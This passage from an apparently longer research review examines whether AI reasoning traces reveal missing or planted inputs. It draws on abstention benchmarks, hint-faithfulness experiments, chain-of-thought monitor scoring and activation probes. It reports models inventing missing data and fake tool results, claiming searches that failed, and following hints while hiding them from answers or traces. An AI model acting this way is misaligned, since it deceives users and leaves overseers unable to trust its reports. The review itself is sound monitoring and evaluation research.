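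Almost all of o3's difference came from contradictions. For absent objects, the category closest to a missing input, o3 was no more likely to mention the problem in its reasoning than in its answer, and GPT-4o was only 5 points more likely. When these models didn't tell the user that an object was absent, they usually hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning either.

The contrast with the math problems may come from the tasks themselves. A model can't calculate a book's original price without knowing the discount, so it runs into the missing value as soon as it tries, whereas it can describe a frying pan without checking whether there is one. If this explanation is right, traces will reveal missing inputs more reliably when the model needs a specific value that it can't easily invent. None of these studies tests this directly, and the two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways.

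Yan and colleagues also let the models choose between answering and asking a question. o3 asked a question in only 14 percent of cases, though 99 percent of its questions were relevant to the flaw. When the prompt required a question, o3 asked about the flaw 95 percent of the time. But requiring a question suggests that something needs clarifying, and the researchers tested the requirement only on flawed instructions. It would also make a model question instructions that have no flaw.

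### The effect of reasoning training

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, models without reasoning training often did better. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and three others abstained on 44 to 55 percent of the GSM8K problems with a missing number, compared with 16 to 25 percent for the three reasoning models in the table above. But the two groups differ in many ways besides reasoning.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison. It combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary information. For example, a question about how much medicine to give a dog includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others have a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or require a subjective judgment. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in math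 and science problems.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. They report that the reasoning models often invented the missing context, and that the models gave definitive answers even when their traces expressed uncertainty. Letting the models reason longer made their answers to ordinary problems more accurate but generally made them abstain less.

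A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. It would therefore misjudge many individual responses, but these errors matter less in an average over thousands of questions, unless the judge makes more of them on one kind of model.

Two other experiments suggest that the cause lies in training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to their unsolvable formulas. The model then wrote much longer responses and abstained less often.

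Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, attribute this to standard reinforcement learning, which rewards models for producing answers and gives them no way to learn that a problem has none. If every training problem has an answer, a guess that is right 5 percent of the time earns more reward on average than abstaining, which earns none.

Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 56 percent of the GSM8K problems with a missing number, slightly more than any other model that Fan and colleagues tested. The effect probably depends on which tasks and rewards the training includes rather than on whether the model learns to write a trace. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

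### Broken tools and absent files

In training, OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure in three settings where earlier models had been particularly deceptive. In coding tasks, it introduced an obstacle that the model couldn't overcome, such as missing network access. In tasks that required a web browser or another tool, it disabled the tool or made it return error codes. From ordinary requests, it removed important content, such as an image.

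The table shows the results, including those from the chart test described earlier. The first three rows give the share of responses that counted as deceptive, so lower is better. The last row gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, so higher is better.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Charts with the image removed | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
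| Coding with an obstacle | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| AbstentionBench | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The improvement was much larger on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks, than on AbstentionBench. One reason may be that models learn to admit to the kinds of gaps in their training tasks but don't fully generalize to other kinds, as Ahmed and colleagues found with black and wrong images. But AbstentionBench also includes false premises and matters of opinion, which call for a different response than a broken tool does, so the comparison is only suggestive.

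These rates describe responses, so they don't show what changed in the model's traces when the rate for broken tools fell from 0.61 to 0.11. The model may have started to disclose failures that it previously mentioned only in its trace, which would leave fewer concealed gaps to find. It may also have started to notice failures it previously missed, which would make the trace more informative.

Anthropic's test of what it calls *input hallucination* is even closer to the failures a developer is likely to encounter. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test has two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains requests that require a tool the model doesn't have, such as requests to run code or query a database. The other refers to missing material, such as an attachment or the text for a placeholder that the software never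 filled in.

The published percentages are the share of responses that invented nothing, so higher is better. Mythos Preview scored 93.8 percent on missing material, inventing something in response to about 31 of the 500 prompts, and 84.8 percent on unavailable tools, inventing something in response to about 76 of the 500. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 35.1 percent on unavailable tools and its successor, Opus 4.6, 26.0 percent, so a newer model can do worse than the one it replaces, as with mirages.

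The earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call followed by a fake result, as if a database had responded. This could confuse a developer more than an imagined chart would, because real calls and results appear in similar blocks in transcripts. The application's log would show that no tool ran. Mythos Preview typically stated that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

These figures are no longer the latest. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, though that description also covers hallucinations that don't involve missing inputs.

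### Training a model to stop

Qiu and colleagues developed GRIL, a training method that rewards a model for stopping when it lacks a premise. GRIL turns each math problem into a conversation of up to four turns, and half of the problems are missing a sentence. If the model tries to solve an incomplete problem, it receives negative feedback and can try again. If it replies that it has too little information, the software supplies the missing sentence and the model can then solve the problem.

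For an incomplete problem, the total reward is

reward = 0.3 × *r* × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × *s*.

Here *r* is the basic reward for detecting the gap, *n* is the number of turns the model used before it asked, and *s* is the reward for a correct final answer. Each of those turns halves the reward for detection. If the problem is complete, the model earns a reward for a correct answer and loses 2 points if it asks for more information.

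To see what this encourages, suppose the basic rewards are all 1 and the model can solve any complete problem. On an incomplete problem, it earns 1 if it asks immediately, and 0.85 if it first tries to answer and then asks. On a complete problem, it earns 1 if it answers immediately, and 1 − 2 = −1 if it asks first. If *p* is the probability that the problem is incomplete, asking first earns 2*p* − 1 on average and answering first earns 1 − 0.15*p*, so asking first is better only when *p* is above about 0.93.

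This strongly discourages false alarms, which makes sense during training because a model that answers too soon gets a second chance. But a real user may believe the wrong answer, so a developer might want a model to ask when it is much less certain.

The researchers tested the method on four models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of incomplete GSM8K problems that each model identified. The second column shows results with an added instruction that problems may lack information, and the third shows results after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

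| Model | Original | With instruction | Fine-tuned | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 45.7 | 64.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 96.5 |

For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the instruction alone. GRIL had a clearer advantage after the model received the missing sentence. Qwen2.5-3B detected slightly fewer gaps after GRIL than after ordinary fine-tuning, but it solved 73.5 percent of the problems instead of 62.7 percent because it made better use of that sentence.

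False alarms stayed rare after training. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, the two Qwen2.5 models had precisions of 0.96 and 0.98, so they wrongly questioned roughly 2 to 4 percent of the complete ones. They also became better at solving complete problems. This trade-off is much better than the one Ahmed and colleagues achieved with images, but it may be easier to tell whether a short math problem has all its numbers than whether an image matches a question.

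Qiu and colleagues also measured how much of each response came after the model's first expression of doubt. On three of Fan and colleagues' problem sets, training reduced this share from 63 to 27 percent for the swapped questions, but only from 37 to 30 percent for GSM8K and 43 to 40 percent for the formulas. The trained models were much more likely to report a gap, but they didn't always stop soon after noticing it.

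The researchers acknowledge that real applications lack a reliable environment that can always identify and supply what is missing. They also acknowledge that they created every gap by deleting a condition from a math problem. The models did improve on general-knowledge questions with deleted premises, but these gaps were artificial too.

Huang and colleagues found that training a model on reasoning traces can make it less likely to ask for missing information. They fine-tuned one model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which included requests for missing information, and another on the same answers together with the traces that preceded them. The model trained only on answers asked for information on 78 percent of the problems with a missing premise, compared with 57 percent for the model also trained on traces. But the answers-only model also raised more false alarms and solved fewer of the complete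 problems.

### When an assumption is helpful

These experiments mostly treat an answer to an incomplete problem as a failure. That is reasonable for a math test, but people often leave out details and expect others to fill them in sensibly. Someone who asks for a soup recipe without saying how many people will eat it would probably rather get a recipe for four than be asked how many.

Huang and colleagues describe a user who asks how many 60-centimeter tiles to buy for a living room 6 meters long. They argue that any specific answer is meaningless without the width. But a model could still say that ten tiles fit along the length, so the user needs ten for every 60 centimeters of width. It could also say that a room 4 meters wide would need 70. Both replies are useful because the user can see that the width is missing and correct any assumption about it.

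An assumption about the dog's weight would be harder to defend. Even if the answer stated the assumption, a worried owner might skip to the dose, and a wrong dose could hurt the dog. The model should instead ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose from it.

The studies use different criteria for an acceptable reply. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention, so they would probably accept the reply about tiles. Fan and colleagues' grader looked for a statement that the problem lacked information, so it would accept "$26 if the discount was 25 percent, but the problem doesn't give one". It rejected the answer DeepSeek-R1 gave, which mentioned the assumption without explaining that it was necessary. Some responses that Fan and colleagues count as failures are therefore closer to poorly labeled assumptions than to fabrications.

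OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which helps to distinguish an assumption from concealment. If a search fails and the model answers from its training, it conceals nothing as long as it tells the user so. If it writes "according to my search", it misrepresents what it did, whether or not its trace mentions the failure. DeepSeek-R1's answer about the book is a milder case, since it disclosed the assumption but not the judgment that the problem was unsolvable.

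Under this definition, a model that fills in the dog's weight without comment in its trace or its answer hasn't misrepresented any reasoning that an observer can read. Internal evidence might still show that the model registered the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable even when they fail to abstain. The owner gets the same unexplained dose whether or not the model registered the gap.

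## Experiments that plant or restore an input

If a reasoning trace never mentions a sales chart, a developer might conclude that the model didn't receive the chart. Researchers can test this kind of inference by planting an input, so they know the model received it, and checking whether the trace mentions it. They can also withhold an input, ask the model whether it matters, and then restore it to see whether it does.

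### The hint experiment

The usual plant is a hint that points to a wrong answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) credits the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer can sway a model that never mentions the suggestion in its reasoning. Young ran a large version of the experiment on 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. It has four steps:

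1. Ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hint always names a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The switch suggests that the model used the hint but doesn't prove it, because Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without. A model that answers B on some runs and C on others might have switched to C for some other reason.

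Young also used five other hints. One is a claim that the model chose the target option in an earlier conversation, and another reorders the options so that the target always comes first. The remaining three give the target in a tag that looks like part of the dataset, a note about which answer the automatic grader accepts, or an answer key that someone obtained without permission.

Chen and colleagues had used the same six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that they found acknowledgment rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a similar test, with rates of 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's own rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 percent.

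Acknowledgment rates for the same model therefore range from 39 to 75 percent across three studies. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the company hosting the model may have updated it. The rate in a single study depends as much on the hint and the judge as on the model.

The table shows six of Young's 12 models. The first column of figures is based on another model's judgment of whether the trace relied on the hint. The other two columns are based on a simpler search for keywords, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in the trace and in the answer. All figures are percentages of the cases in which the model switched.

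| Model | Trace relies on the hint | Telltale word in trace | Telltale word in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

Larger models weren't reliably more open about the hint. QwQ-32B is about the same size as OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, but the judge found that QwQ-32B's traces relied on the hint in only 56 percent of cases.

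### What silence about an input shows

The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so a trace that merely mentioned the professor didn't count. A developer who wants to know whether an input arrived can be less strict, because a trace in which the model quotes a hint and then dismisses it still shows that the hint was there. The results under the two standards differ most for the professor hint. By the judge's standard, models acknowledged it in 54 percent of cases, but about 97 percent of the traces contained one of the telltale words.

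Young's follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), applies the word search to the traces of 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer. At least one of the listed words appeared in 9,222 traces, or 88 percent. The other 12 percent contained none of them, although the model had received the hint and had probably followed it. The share of traces that don't mention the hint may be higher than 12 percent, because the lists include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could appear by chance. It could also be lower, since a trace can refer to a hint in other words.

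Even a silence rate of 12 percent would mislead developers during debugging if uploads rarely fail. Suppose one image upload in 100 fails, and traces don't mention 12 percent of the images that do arrive. Out of 1,000 requests, at most 10 traces would leave out the image because it was missing, and about 119 would leave it out although the model had it. A developer who took silence to mean a failed upload would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

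Models may also mention ordinary inputs in their reasoning less often than they mention Young's hints, because a leaked answer key is stranger than a chart the user meant to attach. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If the same holds for attachments, which are usually helpful, a trace that doesn't mention an attachment is almost no evidence that the model didn't receive it.

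The experiments also discard every case in which the hint didn't change the answer, but *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* examined these cases too. Models kept their correct answer 67 to 76 percent of the time, and many didn't mention the misleading cue when they did. An input can therefore be in a model's context without affecting its answer or appearing in its reasoning trace.

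*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the view that omitting a hint makes a trace unfaithful. It objects that this standard assumes a model's internal computation can be written out as a step-by-step story. A model may leave out a hint because any written account is shorter than the computation behind it. This is a reasonable defense of the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to infer what the model received, since the hint was in the context whether or not the omission was misleading.

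### What the answer leaves out

Traces revealed much more about the context than answers did. In Young's follow-up, 5,820 of the 10,506 responses had a telltale word in the trace but not in the answer, and only 48 had one in the answer but not in the trace. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of the traces mentioned a hint but none of the 819 answers did.

Of the six hints, the one about the answer key is the closest to confidential material. In 63 percent of the cases where models followed it, the source of the answer appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. Young suggests that this is a side effect of training. If rewards depend only on the final answer, a model may learn to keep anything suspicious out of it while still using that information to reason in the trace. A simpler explanation may account for some of the difference, since traces are usually much longer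 than answers and have more room for such details.

Anyone who shows traces to users should therefore expect them to contain material from the context that the answer leaves out. Young's hints contained no personal data, so his rates don't measure how often a trace would repeat a customer's address. But a developer can't assume that a model will keep private information out of its traces just because it keeps it out of its answers.

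### When a model needs its trace

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, defends the usefulness of traces. METR accepts that traces leave things out, but asks whether they contain enough for developers to monitor models in practice. It suggests thinking of a trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning. If a model can't do a task without the scratchpad, whatever the task requires should appear on it.

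METR gave models clues that let them answer questions they otherwise couldn't. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it was using one, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that summer. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) describes them as finding that traces are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

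This helps explain why models so often don't mention hints. "The answer is C" takes no working out, so a model can follow it without writing anything down. But if the user asks which of the 12 regions in a sales chart grew fastest, the model will probably have to write down some of the figures and compare them. A long trace with no figures would then be a reason to suspect that the chart was missing.

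But a model may need its trace for a task without needing it for every input. In the medical test by Bürger and colleagues, the model had to write out a long diagnosis, but it could take the patient's sex into account without an extra step, and its trace almost never mentioned that influence. The argument from necessity works best for inputs the model must process piece by piece.

The argument also gives a developer no reason to trust the figures in a trace, because a model that needs figures and has no chart can invent them, as it does in a mirage. It gives only some reason to be suspicious when a trace contains no figures.

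### Scoring a monitor

Claims about whether a monitor can tell what influenced a model need a common measure. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) proposed one. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim et al., 2026) explains it and applies it to models that accept images.

Under this measure, a monitor's score is the product of two rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the *true negative rate* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. Suppose a hint influenced 60 answers out of 100. A monitor that flags 45 of those 60 and doesn't flag 36 of the other 40 has rates of 0.75 and 0.9, so it scores 0.675. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that flags everything scores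 1 × 0 = 0.

Nobody knows exactly which answers a hint influenced, because the model sometimes picks the hinted option even without the hint. The researchers therefore ask each question ten times with the hint and ten times without it. They compare how often the model picks the hinted option in each case, as in the "12 percent" example, to find the smallest share of answers that the hint must have influenced. The measure uses this share to adjust the true positive rate, so a monitor can do well without flagging every hinted answer.

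### A hint that contradicts the picture

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used math problems in which the image contained the whole question, including the diagram and the options, and added a misleading hint as text. They kept only problems that the model usually solved from the image alone, so any switch to the hinted answer meant that it had followed the text instead.

A monitor read each trace in one of two tests. In the first, it was told what the hint was and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the second, it wasn't told about any hint and judged whether the model had based its answer on the image.

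The results depended on the models' training. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a reasoning model, mentioned the hints fairly openly, so a monitor that had been told what to look for did well. A monitor without that information often mistook the same traces for careful visual reasoning. Two older models without reasoning training showed the reverse pattern. They rarely mentioned the hints, but their short traces made it easy to see that the answer didn't follow from the picture.

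One of the older models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had to find an angle. According to the hint, the model had bribed a staff member for the exam solution, and the answer was D, or 90 degrees. The model calculated 55 degrees, noted that this matched none of the options, and answered D without mentioning the bribe in its trace. The monitor looking for the hint classified it as ignored, while the other monitor detected that the answer did not follow from the reasoning.

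Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking was asked to find the length of a tangent to a circle and given a hint that a Stanford professor had chosen C. It correctly derived D, considered whether it had made a mistake, checked its work, and got D again. Then it wrote that the user had instructed it to follow the professor, and answered C. This time, the monitor with information about the hint detected its influence, and the other monitor judged that the answer was based on the image.

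The hint contained only what the professor had indicated, with no instruction to follow him. This trace is therefore correct about one input but appears to include another that didn't exist. A developer who trusted the trace completely would look for an instruction that wasn't there.

These results partly support METR's optimism. Reasoning models put the evidence in their traces, even though they could have followed the hint without reasoning about it. But a reader had to know what to look for. This is less of a problem in debugging than in general monitoring, because a developer who suspects a failed upload already knows which input to search the trace for.

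The result doesn't seem to depend on one weak monitor. InternVL3-38B detected hints about as well as the original monitor but was worse at judging whether an answer came from the image. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tried on part of the judging task, did about as well as the original.

### Restoring what was missing

Hint experiments measure how often traces report an input that the model has. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tests instead whether models can predict how much a missing input matters. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, gave a model one of two inputs, asked what it would answer with both, and then supplied both to check its prediction.

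They used four tasks:

- **Film genres.** The model chooses genres for a film from its plot summary and its poster.
- **Function symmetry.** It decides whether a function is even, odd or neither from a formula and a graph that contain the same information.
- **Maximum flow.** It calculates how much can flow through a network from a table of capacities and an equivalent drawing.
- **Driving scenes.** It answers a question about a street scene from six camera views, which the researchers split into two sets of three.

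The ten models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, four open Qwen3.5 models and four open Gemma 4 models. Combining them with four tasks and two ways of withholding an input gives 80 settings.

The prompt tells the model which input it doesn't have. For example, a model given only the poster is told that it hasn't seen the plot summary. It then names the genres, states which genres it would name if it also saw the plot, and chooses one of two statements, either that the poster is sufficient or that it is insufficient and the plot would change the answer. In a separate run, the model gets both inputs and answers. Because the prompt identifies the missing input, the study can't show whether models notice that something is missing. It tests whether they understand how the missing input affects their answer.

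The researchers compare two rates. *Predicted change* is the share of cases in which the model says it would change its current answer if given both inputs. *Executed change* is the share in which it actually changes its answer when given both. If a model calls a film a comedy from its poster, predicts that it would still say comedy after reading the plot, and then says crime when given both, the case counts only toward executed change.

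The researchers grade a model's claims that its input was insufficient by precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of these claims that were right, meaning that restoring the input changed the answer. *Recall* is the share of changed answers for which the model had claimed that its input was insufficient. Low recall means that models often acted on incomplete input without warning, which the researchers call a *silent sufficiency failure*.

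The table gives the median for each task across its 20 settings, as a percentage.

| Task | Predicted change | Executed change | Called insufficient | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| Function symmetry | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Maximum flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Driving scenes | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 100.0 | 58.6 |

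Executed change was higher than predicted change in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, restoring the input changed no answers. The precision figures for function symmetry and maximum flow mean little, because models hardly ever called their input insufficient on those tasks.

### How much of the gap is overconfidence

The difference between 9.6 and 70.1 percent exaggerates the models' lack of self-knowledge. To predict a change, a model has to name the new answer without having seen the input that would produce it. Suppose a model assigns a 70 percent chance to the plot changing its list of genres, spread evenly over 20 possible new lists. Its current list, at 30 percent, is still the best single guess. A model that reasoned perfectly could therefore predict no change every time, even while estimating that most of its answers would change.

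The claim of insufficiency is a fairer test because the model only has to indicate whether its answer would change. The models fell far short on this test too. They labeled their input insufficient for 11.6 percent of films, although restoring the other input changed 70.1 percent of the answers.

The film answers are also unstable. A change of one genre in a list counts as a different answer. When the eight open models had only one input, switching from the plain prompt to the one that asked for a self-report changed the answer for about 60 percent of films. Much of the executed change could therefore come from models switching between similar lists whenever anything in the prompt changes. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this sensitivity from the effect of the restored input.

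They checked whether the gap depends on these choices. When both sides of the comparison used the plain prompt, the open models still changed 60.6 percent of their film answers, against a predicted 8.8 percent. With a much looser rule, which counts two lists as matching if they share at least half of their combined genres, actual change fell to 22.1 percent and predicted change to 0.4 percent. The models still underestimated the effect of the missing input, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what counts as a new answer.

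The wording of the question also affects the predictions. The standard prompt told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, and described this as the expected response in that case. When the researchers removed that sentence for two of the larger open models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3 to 32.0 percent, still well below the executed change of 68.8 percent for the same models.

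The two math tasks reveal a different kind of mistake. A network drawing contains everything needed to calculate the maximum flow, so a model that calls it sufficient is correct, but it may overestimate its own ability to read the drawing. GPT-5.6 Terra got 81 percent of these problems right from the table and only 39 percent from the drawing, though both contained the same information. The developer's problem would therefore have been how well the model reads drawings rather than missing information.

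### A worked example with reasoning switched on

For the main results, Javadov and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode because some models got stuck in loops and ran out of space before they answered. The study therefore grades structured reports that models wrote on request, not reasoning traces. Models might understand their situation better with reasoning switched on.

The researchers repeated the experiment with reasoning switched on for Gemma 4 E2B and Gemma 4 E4B, the two small models that rarely got stuck. On the film task, the median share of inputs that the models called insufficient rose from 4.1 to 24.1 percent. But restoring the missing input changed 78.4 percent of their answers, so the models still gave no warning for most of the answers that changed.

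Nearly all the improvement came from cases where the models had the poster but not the plot. For Gemma 4 E2B in this setting, with reasoning on, the published percentages work out to roughly these counts per 1,000 cases.

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called insufficient | 536 | 31 | 567 |
| Called sufficient | 389 | 44 | 433 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

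The model called the poster insufficient in 567 cases and changed its answer when it got the plot in 536 of them, a precision of about 95 percent. It changed its answer in 925 cases overall, so its recall was about 58 percent. In the other 389 of those cases, it had said that the poster was enough. With reasoning off, it called the poster insufficient only 59 times in 1,000, and the number of cases where it said the poster was enough and then changed its answer was about 870.

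A precision of 95 percent is only slightly better than chance here, because 92.5 percent of all the answers changed and a model that called posters insufficient at random would have been right that often. Gemma 4 E2B called the poster insufficient for 58 percent of the answers that changed and about 41 percent of those that didn't, so the claim was only weak evidence about any particular film. The claims better distinguished the answers that changed on the driving questions, where the median precision was 100 percent although only 28.7 percent of answers changed, but that task has just 55 questions.

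Gemma 4 E2B also predicted a different answer more often with reasoning on. It predicted a change in about 455 of the 1,000 cases, while 925 changed. No other setting in the rerun came closer to the actual number. This is better evidence about small models than about current reasoning models, because the researchers didn't test GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on.

### Explaining answers that used both inputs

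Javadov and colleagues also gave models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each one alone. They then compared these claims with the answers the models gave when given only one input.

On the film task, the models' claims implied in 48.8 percent of cases that the plot alone would have produced the same answer and the poster alone would not. The separate runs showed this pattern in only 25.5 percent of cases. The models implied that they needed both inputs in 14.3 percent of cases, compared with 38.0 percent in the runs. A developer should therefore check a model's claim that an image made no difference to its answer before removing the image.

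Some of these answers may not have depended much on either input. Given only a film's title, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B achieved 93 percent of its score with the plot and poster together. It had evidently learned about many of the films in training. Since posters usually show the title, a model that appears to use the artwork may only be recognizing the title.

The results on the driving questions are more favorable to self-reports. For each question, the benchmark's creators noted which camera shows the relevant evidence. When a model's claims pointed to just one of the two sets of cameras, that set contained the evidence in 283 of 291 cases. When the runs with one set at a time pointed to only one set, it was the right one in 152 of 175 cases. The models could evidently tell where the evidence was, even though they were poor judges of whether their answers would change without it.

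## Measurements inside the model

If a trace never mentions a missing chart, the model may not have detected that the chart was missing, or it may have detected this without writing it down. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a token. This requires access to the model's internals, so most researchers study small open models. The main exception is Anthropic, which has studied its own models.

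### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A developer could build one for the sales chart in four steps:

1. Ask the model many questions about charts, attach the chart in half of the cases, and save the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Label each case "chart present" or "chart missing".
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
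4. Test it on questions that weren't in its training data.

For a list of activations *h*, a typical linear probe calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *p* is the estimated probability that the chart is missing. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers keep the classifier this simple so that it can't do much reasoning of its own. If it works, the information was already there in an accessible form.

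This probe would probably work but show very little. A chart adds many image tokens to the input, so a probe could detect that they are absent even if the model made no use of that information. A better probe would have to distinguish questions about a missing chart from both questions that come with their chart and questions that don't need one.

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, because activations contain a lot that has no effect on a given answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations that carry the information and see whether the model's behavior changes.

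### Signals that a problem has no answer

Yi Liu and colleagues trained probes on five small reasoning models for *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They used pairs of math problems, one answerable and one with a flaw such as a deleted number. The prompt told the models to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

The probes read activations from throughout each trace and averaged their estimates over the tokens so far. Their accuracy rose over the trace and ended above 80 percent for most of the models. On an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable problems, a probe that accurate must flag at least 60 percent of the unanswerable ones. Four of the five models abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable problems, so the signal was probably present in some cases where the model failed to abstain.

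But the probes may have been picking up what the model had already written. Once a trace includes "the problem doesn't define this operation", the activations will reflect those words, and a probe can detect the flaw even if the activations contain no information about it beyond what's in the text. Probe accuracy that rises during the trace fits this explanation. The main results include no comparison with a classifier that reads only the trace's text, and they don't separate the problems the model answered from those on which it abstained.

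Liu and colleagues then had software insert text into the trace when the probe's estimate passed a threshold. The text warned the model of signs of missing information and instructed it to stop if its reasoning depended on anything unspecified. Abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17–54 percent, depending on the model, to 61–78 percent. Accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 3 percentage points.

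The inserted text gives the model new information and an instruction, which might have worked at any point in the trace. It doesn't strengthen the internal signal itself. The best evidence that the probe contributed is a comparison of triggers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 74 percent of the unanswerable problems when the probe triggered the instruction, but on 42 percent when the researchers triggered the same instruction by interrupting the model and checking whether it would answer "I don't know". The probe's advantage was about 8 percentage points for the other two models in this comparison.

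*You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a similar finding by Lavi and colleagues, who used human labels of whether a question was answerable to find a direction in the activations that detects missing information the model doesn't mention. It also reports that trained classifiers tend to learn the quirks of their training data and do worse on other kinds of question. A developer who trained a probe on math problems therefore couldn't assume that it would detect a failed upload.

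### Probing for mirages

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for signs of mirages in models that had been given the image. They suspected that a model might ignore the image and answer as it would have without one. A single response can't show this, so they ran each question with and without its image and compared the two runs.

Suppose a model is shown a sales chart and answers "12 percent." The researchers then ask again without the chart. If the model gives the same answer in similar words (a score above 0.7 on a measure of shared vocabulary), the first response counts as *mirage-like*. If it instead says that it can't see a chart, the first response counts as *non-mirage-like*. The researchers discarded all other cases as ambiguous.

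The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question to keep the probes from simply learning which topics produce mirages. When one version led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage-like one, they kept one of each as a matched pair. They also trained a text baseline, a simple classifier that uses only the words in the response.

The final results cover two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, and three benchmarks. In every layer, the researchers probed the individual attention heads, the outputs of the two main components, and the *residual stream*, which carries information from layer to layer. The table shows the percentage of responses classified correctly with all three benchmarks combined. Its probe results are for the residual stream. The difference probe uses the change in activations when the model gets the image.

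| Model and data | Text baseline | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, matched pairs | 64.9 | 72.2 | 91.8 |
| Ovis, all examples | 75.7 | 71.4 | 92.1 |
| Qwen, matched pairs | 52.2 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen, all examples | 72.8 | 59.0 | 84.4 |

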